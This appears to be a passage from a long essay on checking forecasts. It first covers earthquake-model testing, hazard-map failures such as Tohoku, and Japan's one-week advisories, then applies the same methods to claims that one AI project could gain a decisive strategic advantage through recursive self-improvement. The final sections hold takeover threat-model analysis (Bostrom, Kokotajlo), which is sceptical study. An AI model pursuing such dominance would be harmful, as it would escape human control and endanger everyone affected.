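Italy began its own ten-year experiment in 2010. Iturrieta and colleagues found that the best models combined more than a century of earthquake records with information about faults. The rankings stayed stable over time, which suggests that ten years were enough to tell good models from poor ones in Italy. No model adequately described how earthquakes clustered in space, but the models with fault information came closer.

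This differs from the RELM result, in which forecasts based on small recent earthquakes often did better than those based on maps of faults. The two countries have different faults and historical records, so the best source of information may depend on the region. A government should therefore be wary of adopting a model just because it won a competition somewhere else.

*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) compares weekly earthquake forecasts for Italy from 2005 to 2020. The forecasts come from two versions of ETAS, a different type of model called STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probabilities), and two *ensembles*, which average the forecasts of the other three models. Lower scores are better.

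| Model | Poisson score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS, first version | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| ETAS, second version | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| STEP | 3.02 | 0.8465 |
| Ensemble weighted by past scores | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| Ensemble weighted by regression | 2.69 | 0.8421 |

STEP came last on both scores, but a different model came first on each. If a model expects x earthquakes in a cell and y occur, the quadratic score is (x − y)² and the Poisson score is x − y × ln x, and lower is better for both. Suppose one earthquake occurs in a cell where one model expected 0.001 and another expected 0.01. Their quadratic scores are 0.998 and 0.980, while their Poisson scores are 6.9 and 4.6. The Poisson score therefore gives much more credit for raising a tiny probability tenfold. That seems right for earthquakes, because a warning may be useful even when the chance of an earthquake is only 1 percent.

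Brehmer and colleagues also found that several models were poorly calibrated, meaning their expected numbers of earthquakes did not match how often earthquakes followed. The test was less powerful than its almost 50 million comparisons (8,993 cells on 5,514 days) make it sound, because the forecasts covered overlapping weeks and almost all the cells had no earthquake. The period also started five years before the Italian experiment, so part of the test was a backtest.

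### A new model tested on old earthquakes

The US Geological Survey has developed a model, UCERF3-ETAS, that combines ETAS with a long-term model of faults, in which a fault that has recently broken is less likely to break again until strain has built up. The agency has used UCERF3-ETAS to issue forecasts during important sequences, including the one at Ridgecrest in 2019.

In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) ran UCERF3-ETAS for every day from August 2008 to August 2018. For each day, they used only the earthquakes before midnight as input and simulated the next 24 hours 100,000 times. Researchers can count how many of the simulated days had as many earthquakes as the real one, so they don't have to assume that earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution.

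They compared the simulations with 17,655 earthquakes of at least magnitude 2.5. The simulated and observed numbers of earthquakes generally matched, especially during major aftershock sequences. The model forecast *swarms* poorly. These are bursts of similar-sized earthquakes without one clear main shock. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* (Serafini, Werner and colleagues, 2025), identified a 2014 swarm near Sheldon in northwest Nevada as the main failure. ETAS predicts few aftershocks from a small earthquake, so it does badly when many small earthquakes occur without a large one.

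UCERF3-ETAS had a positive information gain over the 27 older models in most periods. But the comparison was slightly unfair to the older models, which had to make their forecasts in advance, whereas UCERF3-ETAS was described in 2017, after most of the test earthquakes had happened. The disappointing record of the HKJ combinations is a reason to expect its lead to shrink. Testing the model on new earthquakes under CSEP's rules would show by how much.

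### Should large earthquakes count for more?

The usual scores give a magnitude 4 earthquake the same weight as a magnitude 7, and smaller earthquakes are far more common. A model can therefore rank first by forecasting small aftershocks well, even if it does nothing to forecast the earthquakes that destroy cities. When the Californian researchers tested next-day models on earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.95, they had only seven from January 2013 to July 2016 and six from October 2016 to August 2018. The information gains changed sharply after each one.

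Schoenberg and Schorlemmer argue that most versions of ETAS forecast the largest earthquakes scarcely better than a model that assumes the same constant rate everywhere. This seems too harsh for large earthquakes that follow others. ETAS raises the chance of a large earthquake after a moderate one, and at Ridgecrest a magnitude 6.4 earthquake came before the magnitude 7.1. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer also cite a study of simulated earthquakes in which ETAS could forecast about 20 percent of the largest. Their criticism is stronger for large earthquakes that don't follow a moderate one.

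One remedy is to weight each earthquake by a function of its magnitude, as Schoenberg (2025), in *Magnitude-weighted goodness-of-fit scores for earthquake forecasting*, has proposed. In a talk at a CSEP workshop, Schoenberg (2024) suggested the weight

w = 10^(4.8 + 1.5m)

where m is the magnitude. This is roughly the energy that the earthquake releases in joules. Each step up in magnitude multiplies the weight by about 32, so a magnitude 7 earthquake counts about 32,000 times as much as a magnitude 4. In a record of a thousand magnitude 4 earthquakes and one magnitude 7, the largest earthquake would make up 0.1 percent of the events but 97 percent of the weight.

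Giving large earthquakes more weight would encourage researchers to study where such earthquakes are likely, instead of refining their counts of small aftershocks. But a single earthquake could then decide which model wins. A model that happened to forecast a high rate in the cell where it struck would beat a better model that had forecast a lower rate there, and researchers might not discover the mistake for decades.

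A related measure, the Q-score, uses only the largest 5 percent of earthquakes. It divides the average rate a model gave to the times and places of those earthquakes by its average rate overall. A model that cannot single out large earthquakes should score about 1. *The Q-Score* (Jansson Valter, Arjon and colleagues, 2026) proves this under certain conditions and shows that the score becomes reliable as the number of earthquakes grows.

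The Q-score is very unstable, however, when there are few earthquakes. Suppose a model's average rate is 0.001, and it gave rates of 0.1, 0.002 and 0.001 to the year's three largest earthquakes. Its Q-score is about 34, but without the first earthquake it would be 1.5.

The real scores have been similarly erratic. Only three of the 44 Californian earthquakes in the 2014 data were in the top 5 percent by size. In *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025), a version of STEP came first among the CSEP models in 2012, second in 2014 and last in 2017. A version of ETAS typically did best, which is some evidence against dismissing ETAS for larger earthquakes. *Evaluation of ETAS and STEP Forecasting Models for California Seismicity* used other methods and found STEP slightly better than ETAS from 2013 to 2017. Neither result is a strong reason to prefer one model over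 the other.

Even with different scores, CSEP's tests would still miss much of what determines official estimates of earthquake danger. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer point out that these estimates depend mainly on models of large faults, and that CSEP has never influenced those models as far as they know. CSEP treats each earthquake as a point, although a large one can break hundreds of kilometres of fault. Attempts to test forecasts for particular faults have failed because nobody has found a reliable automatic way to decide which sections broke.

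Testing models on the whole world is a better way to get more large earthquakes. *Results from the high resolution global experiment* (Werner, 2017) reports a test on 200 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.95 from less than two years, in which all the models forecast the number of earthquakes well. But if earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, only about two of those 200 would reach magnitude 8. Even a global test would therefore have to run for a long time to show whether a model's success carries over to the largest earthquakes.

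## From smaller earthquakes to the largest

No region has had enough magnitude 8 and 9 earthquakes since modern instruments came into use for seismologists to count how often they happen there. Seismologists therefore extrapolate from smaller ones, using a pattern that Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described in the 1940s. The Gutenberg-Richter law is

log₁₀ N = a − b × M

where N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a given region and period, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. If b is exactly 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude.

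Suppose a region has 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per decade. Since log₁₀ 100 is 2, a must be 7. The law then gives ten earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more per decade and one of magnitude 7 or more. It also gives one of magnitude 8 or more per century and one of magnitude 9 or more per thousand years.

A small error in b greatly changes the estimated rate of the largest earthquakes. If b is 0.9, the region should have a magnitude 9 earthquake about every 400 years, and if b is 1.1, about every 2,500 years. With only 100 earthquakes in a decade of records, the standard error of b is about 0.1, so the records could not rule out either value.

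More records would narrow that range, but they would not show where the law stops applying. An earthquake's size depends mainly on the area of fault that breaks, and every fault has an end. If the region cannot produce anything above magnitude 8, the true rate of magnitude 9 earthquakes is zero instead of one per thousand years. The number of earthquakes above magnitude 5 would hardly change, since the law predicts only 0.1 per decade above magnitude 8. By the 3/n rule, we would need about 300 years without a magnitude 8 earthquake to be reasonably sure that the true rate is lower than the law predicts, and about 3,000 years for magnitude 9.

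### Why Japan did not expect a magnitude 9

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Tohoku, the northeastern part of Japan's main island. The tsunami poured over sea walls 10 metres high, and more than 19,000 people died. Officials had expected a much smaller earthquake there. They had put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years at 99 percent for the stretch off Miyagi prefecture. The 2011 earthquake released about 150 times as much energy as one of that size.

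*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the mistake to several assumptions that supported each other. Officials had divided the plate boundary into segments and assumed that these would not break together, but five of them did. The available records showed no magnitude 9 earthquake there, and a 1980 theory by Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori seemed to explain why. They had compared the largest known earthquakes at boundaries where one plate sinks beneath another, and found that magnitude 9 earthquakes had occurred only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moved faster than 5 centimetres a year. This made physical sense because a young plate is more buoyant and should press harder against the plate above. The plate off Tohoku is much older, so the theory implied that a magnitude 9 earthquake was not to be expected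 there.

The pattern came from too short a record. The world has fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake per decade, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950, so most plate boundaries had not had their largest earthquake in that time. In December 2004 a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the theory allowed a maximum of about 8. When researchers added this earthquake and better measurements of plate speeds to the data, the pattern vanished. The Sumatra earthquake refuted the theory behind the official maximum more than six years before Tohoku, but the 2010 hazard map still relied on a low maximum.

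There were also local warning signs. Plates move past each other either in earthquakes or by sliding quietly. On the Kuril trench, just north of Tohoku, the known magnitude 8 earthquakes accounted for only about a third of the movement, and seismologists had assumed that the rest was quiet sliding. Then researchers found deposits from ancient tsunamis that only much larger earthquakes could have caused. In Tohoku, researchers had found deposits from a tsunami in 869, and satellite measurements suggested that the plates offshore were locked together and building up strain. This evidence about the mechanism should have counted for more than the absence of a magnitude 9 earthquake from a short record.

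A crude extrapolation would have been better than assuming a fixed maximum magnitude. Earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 had struck off Miyagi roughly every 37 years. If b is 1, magnitude 9 earthquakes should be about 32 times rarer, or about one every 1,200 years. The tsunami of 869 came 1,142 years before the one in 2011. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores earthquakes on the neighbouring segments, but the calculation would at least have included a magnitude 9 earthquake among the possibilities.

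False confidence in the estimated maximum probably led to deaths. In Kamaishi, a city with a $1.6 billion breakwater, 935 people died. According to Stein and colleagues, many of them could have evacuated after the warnings but believed they were safe.

### Do large earthquakes follow their own pattern?

The Gutenberg-Richter law gives an average rate but does not indicate which fault will break next. Two other theories try to predict that. The *seismic gap* theory holds that a section of fault is most likely to break if it has been quiet for a long time while its neighbours have not. Ishibashi's warning about Tokai was based on this theory. The *characteristic earthquake* theory, which the Parkfield forecast assumed, holds that each section tends to break in earthquakes of similar size at fairly regular intervals.

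Nobody could test the gap theory at Tokai alone, but the Pacific has many gaps. In 1979 a group of seismologists sorted 125 zones around its rim by their potential for a large earthquake, based largely on the time since the last one. About ten years later, Yan Kagan and David Jackson checked these forecasts against the earthquakes that had occurred since. The long-quiet zones had not produced more large earthquakes than chance would explain, and recently active zones seemed more dangerous.

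Stuart Nishenko and Lynn Sykes, who defended the theory, objected that Kagan and Jackson had counted earthquakes as small as magnitude 7, which can break part of a zone without filling the gap. The objection was fair. Nishenko had already published a more precise forecast that gave the expected magnitude for nearly a hundred zones. In 1995 Kagan and Jackson tested that forecast on five years of new earthquakes, using Nishenko's own definition of success. Significantly fewer of the expected earthquakes had occurred than he had forecast, though five years is short for such a test.

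Supporters can also point to Chile, where researchers warned in 2009 that a stretch of coast that had not had a great earthquake since 1835 had stored enough strain for one of magnitude 8 to 8.5. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck in February 2010. A later study found that much of the largest movement had been outside the gap, so the success was only partial. Chile is also a single case, whereas Kagan and Jackson counted failures as well as successes.

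Seismologists still use this reasoning. In June 2026, after an earthquake off Iwate prefecture in northeastern Japan, an expert said on television that the danger might gradually be rising in a nearby area that had stayed quiet (J-CAST ニュース, *岩手県沖の空白エリアに「応力」が蓄積 地震発生の「切迫性は徐々に高まってきている可能性」専門家が警鐘*, 2026). Like Ishibashi's warning, this one has no deadline, so it cannot be proved wrong.

The characteristic earthquake theory implies that small earthquakes are a poor guide to how often large ones strike. Suppose extrapolating from the small earthquakes on a fault gives a magnitude 7 every 1,000 years, but trenches dug across the fault show that one has struck every 200 years. The extrapolation would then understate the rate fivefold. In 1994 Steven Wesnousky reported a mismatch of this kind on several faults in southern California.

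Kagan replied that the theory explained the observed earthquakes no better than chance. One difficulty is that a few decades of instrument records may not represent the long-term rate of small earthquakes on a single fault. Another is that researchers often draw the boundaries of a fault zone after they know where its large earthquakes were. Wesnousky defended his result. The dispute over individual faults is hard to settle because each has had few large earthquakes. The Tohoku earthquake is stronger evidence against using the theory to set a maximum size, because fault segments that officials expected to break separately broke together.

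### Did the hazard maps fail?

A seismic hazard map shows how likely strong shaking is in each place. Its makers estimate how often earthquakes of each size will occur on each fault, calculate how the shaking fades with distance, and add up the results. Stein and colleagues read Japan's 2010 map as giving less than a 0.1 percent chance of severe shaking within 30 years in the area that suffered it the next year.

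They also list destructive earthquakes in places that maps had shown as fairly safe, including Wenchuan in China in 2008 and Haiti in 2010. Robert Geller, one of the three, had noted in 2011 that every Japanese earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people struck where the official map showed a relatively low risk. He concluded that the map and the methods behind it should be discarded.

Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda answered in 2012 that these critics had misunderstood the method. They argued that a hazard map gives the probability of shaking at each place, so nobody can judge it just by marking where earthquakes occurred. Death tolls are an even worse measure, because they also depend on how many people live nearby and how strong their buildings are.

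An accurate map can also seem wrong by chance. If a map gives each of 1,000 areas a 0.1 percent chance of severe shaking, and the areas are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will be severely shaken. A critic who looks only at an area where this happened will think the map failed. Stein and colleagues accept that studying only large earthquakes biases the results against the maps, because it leaves out all the places where little happened.

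Checking every place on a map would be fairer. If the map shows the shaking that each place has a 10 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years, about 10 percent of places should exceed it in that time. But one large earthquake shakes many places at once, so the share can be far from 10 percent even if the map is correct. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* reports a large scatter in this share across simulated histories. Each region has only one real history, so researchers can hardly tell whether a mismatch comes from a biased map or from chance, although this is easier in larger or more active regions.

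Hanks and his colleagues were right that a few surprises do not discredit the method. But bad luck is a poor explanation for Tohoku, because the map's makers had relied on a maximum that the Sumatra earthquake had already undermined. Stein and his colleagues propose milder changes than Geller does. They want map makers to publish their uncertainties and to check whether a detailed map does better than a very simple one, such as one that spreads the hazard evenly across a region. Both proposals are sensible whether or not bad luck explains Tohoku.

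### When every model in the set is wrong

Map makers usually combine several models and give each a weight. Comparing the models with data can show which is best, but the best one may still be wrong. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems*, developed a way to detect what they call an *ontological error*, in which the whole set of models leaves out the truth.

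The tester first decides which observations, past and future, to treat as alike. This choice, which Marzocchi and Jordan call an *experimental concept*, has to come from outside the models. The tester then uses the original weights to calculate how likely the observed result was under the combined forecast. If the result was very unlikely, the tester rejects the whole set of models.

Suppose three models put the yearly chance of strong shaking at a site at 1, 2 and 4 percent, and experts give them equal weights. Strong shaking then occurs in 6 of the next 50 years. The chances of at least 6 such years are

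| Model's yearly chance | Chance of 6 or more years in 50 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 2% | 0.05% |
| 4% | 1.4% |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.5% |

A result with a probability of 0.5 percent is good evidence that something is wrong with the whole set of models. Bayes' rule alone would not reveal this. It would raise the weight of the 4 percent model from a third to about 96 percent, because the other two did even worse. A tester who checked the forecast against the same data with these new weights would get a probability of 1.4 percent instead of 0.5. Marzocchi and Jordan prefer the original weights because they make the test more severe.

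The method still needs enough data, and how much it has depends on the experimental concept. Before 2011, a tester who treated the Tohoku plate boundary as unique would have had no magnitude 9 earthquake to use, while one who grouped it with similar boundaries around the world could have used the 2004 Sumatra earthquake. That earthquake was enough to reject every model that capped Sumatra's earthquakes at magnitude 8, because those models gave it a probability of zero.

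### Japan's one-week advisories

A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Tohoku two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake. Partly because of this, Japan introduced an advisory for its northern Pacific coast in December 2022. If an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 strikes in or near the area where a giant one could start, officials put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger within a week at about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 normally (マイナビニュース, *三陸沖M7.7の地震で「後発地震注意情報」 1週間、巨大地震に警戒*, 2026). They ask residents to be ready to flee but don't ask them to evacuate in advance.

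The Nankai Trough has had a similar advisory since 2019. It also has a higher alert, for cases such as a magnitude 8 earthquake on part of the boundary, which requires some residents to evacuate in advance. In March 2026 the government raised the stated chance from about 0.4 percent to 1 percent for the advisory and from about 7 percent to 10 percent for the higher alert, according to 星島頭條's *日本政府上調南海海槽地震機率 發布警告下爆8級以上地震機會升至10%* (2026).

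Japan issued three advisories between August 2024 and August 2026.

| Date of the earthquake | Magnitude | Region | Stated chance of magnitude 8 or more within a week | Did one follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | 7.1 | Nankai Trough | About 0.4% | No |
| 8 December 2025 | 7.5 | Northern Pacific coast | 1% | No |
| 20 April 2026 | 7.7 | Northern Pacific coast | 1% | No |

On the last day of the April advisory, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Hokkaido, Japan's northern island. Qazinform's *M6.2 quake hits Japan's Hokkaido, no tsunami warning issued* reports that the weather agency ruled out a link. The advisory specified magnitude 8, so nobody could claim this earthquake as a success.

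Two other earthquakes came close to the threshold. In January 2025 one of magnitude 6.6 near the Nankai Trough led to an expert review, which ended within hours without an advisory. On 25 June 2026 the agency reported a magnitude of 7.2 for an earthquake off Iwate, but its *moment magnitude*, which measures how far and over what area a fault slipped, was only 6.8. NOWnews' *日本岩手縣7.2強震！氣象廳揭未發「後發警報」原因* reports that the agency did not issue an advisory because the decision is based on moment magnitude. The agency still warned of strong aftershocks for a week, since the danger is above normal even just below magnitude 7.

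If the chance of a giant earthquake really is 1 percent in each advisory week, the probability that 100 such weeks all pass quietly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

One quiet week therefore provides almost no evidence. Suppose someone puts a 50 percent chance on the official probabilities being right and a 50 percent chance on the risk staying at its usual 0.1 percent. All three advisories would pass quietly about 97.6 percent of the time if the official probabilities are right, and 99.7 percent of the time if the risk stays at 0.1 percent. After three quiet advisories, this person's confidence in the official probabilities should fall from 50 to about 49.5 percent. A giant earthquake during a single 1 percent week would have raised it to about 91 percent.

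About 300 advisories would have to pass without a major earthquake to count seriously against the 1 percent figure. The northern system issued two in its first 44 months, and at that rate 300 would take 550 years.

The evidence can come from anywhere in the world. Roughly 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur each year, so 300 take only about 20 years. The original Nankai figure of 0.4 percent came from a worldwide count, in which 6 of 1,437 such earthquakes were followed within a week by a nearby one of about magnitude 8 or more. The trigger for the advisories has therefore occurred more than a thousand times, but six cases are few enough that the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.15 and 0.9 percent. The government reached its new figure of 1 percent by widening the set of past earthquakes it counted, so its choice of which cases to treat as alike more than doubled the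 stated risk.

Smaller earthquakes provide a rough check on the official figures for how often a magnitude 7 leads to a magnitude 8. In California, about 5 percent of earthquakes are followed within a week by a larger one nearby. If the later earthquakes obey the Gutenberg-Richter law, as most versions of ETAS assume, a tenth of these larger earthquakes will exceed the first by at least one magnitude unit. That gives a 0.5 percent chance that a magnitude 7 leads to a magnitude 8, which is close to the official figures. But the calculation applies only where the fault can produce a magnitude 8.

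The claim that the risk is ten times higher than usual is less secure than the 1 percent figure. At the Nankai Trough, a normal risk of 0.1 percent a week adds up to about 80 percent over 30 years, which used to be the official long-term estimate. In September 2025 the government replaced that estimate with two ranges from different models, 60 to 90 percent or more and 20 to 50 percent (*南海海槽地震、首都直下型地震最新災情預估概要（2026年8月）*, 2026). On the second model, the normal weekly risk is 0.014 to 0.044 percent, so an advisory would mean a risk 23 to 70 times higher than usual. Both models assume that strain builds up between great earthquakes, so the size of the increase depends partly on a long-term theory that is hard to test.

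Residents may still learn from quiet weeks to ignore advisories. After the April advisory, the city of Rikuzentakata, which the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed its residents. *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026) reports that 90 percent of those who replied thought such advisories were still necessary, but 31 percent had taken no particular precautions. The head of the city's disaster office expects people to get used to advisories that pass without incident, and he is watching whether they get into the habit of checking their supplies each time or of doing nothing.

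## Applying these tests to claims about AI

Seismologists can check Japan's advisories against more than a thousand earlier earthquakes. No company has yet fully automated AI research, so there is no such record for checking claims about what would follow. One such claim is that if a single project automates AI research, it will gain a lead its rivals cannot close.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead in technology and other resources would let it dominate the world. In the scenario most people associate with Bostrom, one project builds an AI that improves itself, with each version better at designing the next, and soon gets far ahead of everyone else.

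Critics found this too sudden. They expected AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together, trading and stealing each other's ideas. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage.

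Kokotajlo argues from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past 300 years. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads that long. A leading AI project could keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying would speed up less than research, and investors would tolerate years of losses.

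The military part is hard to check. Kokotajlo roughly estimates that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910, but this is a conditional theory whose trigger, a war between the two, can never occur.

### The flaw that Kokotajlo found

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed that, in another part of the argument, he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He explains the mistake in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

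Suppose a leading project has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. Research then speeds up until the rival gains 100 ideas a year, most of them from discoveries that everyone can use. Even if the leader now has 60 ideas that the rival lacks, the rival is only about seven months behind.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a fast but shared takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

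This removes a reason to believe the claim but doesn't show that it is false. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. When a commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered that it might. In the example, the leader's advantage in ideas doubled while its lead in time shrank.

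Kokotajlo found the mistake by rechecking the steps, though no event had exposed it. As far as he could tell, no one who had commented on the original post had noticed it. Analysts can check any theory whose trigger hasn't come in this way, much as Federal Reserve staff review a stress test model before a recession tests it.

The full claim has four links:

1. AI does the research.
2. Its help speeds up research enough to sustain the acceleration.
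3. The gains stay with the leader.
4. The lead becomes decisive power.

The first link is the trigger, and the other three are what would follow from it. All four must hold, so modest doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole, as they did with the Carnegie thresholds.

### Can AI do the research?

Seismologists learn about large earthquakes from small ones, and AI companies can learn about long research projects from short tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's figures for its own systems, and they vary by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for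 writing some kinds of code.

In the October figures, doubling the length of the task multiplied the success rate by 35/46, or about 0.76. If every further doubling did the same, agents would complete about 10 percent of month-long projects. The same calculation with the March figures gives about 1 percent. But this extrapolation may fail for long projects, just as the Gutenberg-Richter law fails for earthquakes that would need a longer fault than the region has. A month-long project requires decisions that a four-hour task does not, such as when to give up on an idea.

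In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those decisions. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

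The human experts gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

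This comes close to a prospective test, because the agents could not look up the answers and twelve of the researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent, which fits the result. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The main weakness is that there were only two papers. If an agent has the same chance of success each time, two failures in two attempts give a 95 percent upper limit of 78 percent on that chance. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much AI development depends on such open-ended research. If most AI development is improving a known score, agents may be closer to automating it than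 the two rejections suggest.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. Its index runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

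Anthropic built this index from its own internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. Such self-reports warrant some caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

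The 26 percent figure also does not mean that research is a quarter of the way to automation. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Its speed would then depend on the tasks that still need people, which may be the hardest to automate.

### Does the acceleration sustain itself?

AI could speed up research without starting the runaway process that Bostrom's scenario requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay constant.

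The difference resembles one in the ETAS model of earthquakes, where a sequence dies out if each earthquake sets off fewer than one aftershock on average, including small ones, and grows if each sets off more than one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number for AI, based on the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones.

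Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI has reached that point. In simplified form, their condition is

r × u × c > 1

The first factor, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Ability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the index. The third, c, is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

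They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so r is 1, and they estimate c at about 6.5. The acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate u, they use a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. That gives

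u ≈ ln(4) / 16 ≈ 9 percent

By this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to reach the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even lower.

But the result is sensitive to the other inputs. One estimate cited in the paper puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so a u of 9 percent would exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. The recent value would be about 17 percent if all of the productivity gain came with the last eight points, and about 13 percent if three quarters of it did. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe their calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

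Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration that has already begun. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the computing power that process uses by 90 percent would reduce the total by 45 percent. Even cutting it to zero would reduce the total by only 50 percent, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress of this kind to cause growth spurts that may run out.

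Small tests show signs of this. The Decoder describes an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements have produced a 33-fold speedup. METR asked six AI models to improve on a late version, and they have made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that many observers think agents are taking only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, a team that measures an agent's speed on the easiest improvements would overestimate how quickly it can make all of them.

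The most direct evidence concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. In November METR published an 11-week study that used interviews, confidential research and data on Anthropic's unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called this figure uncertain.

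If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. This is the strongest evidence so far for the second link, because an outside organisation had access to internal data. But one increase in speed does not show that the speed will keep rising. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training on its own. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from published experiments. Some systems have improved how they produce later improvements, but only in limited settings, and nobody has shown that they accelerate reliably.

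All these measurements date from when people still directed the research. Alfaro and Drehmann found that the relation between one quarter's growth and the next often broke down around a banking crisis. The relation between AI's ability and the speed of research could also change in either direction after full automation.

Forecasts with a deadline offer a slower but cleaner test, because researchers can score them once the date passes. In 2025 METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the forecasters' was 8 percent.

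### Would the gains stay with the leader?

For the third link, researchers have to use similar cases from elsewhere, as economists do when they combine banking crises from many countries. The closest case is probably the American nuclear monopoly. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949, even though, as Kokotajlo points out, it had spies inside the American project. From 1946 the United States also refused to share its nuclear secrets with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb and did not test its own until 1952.

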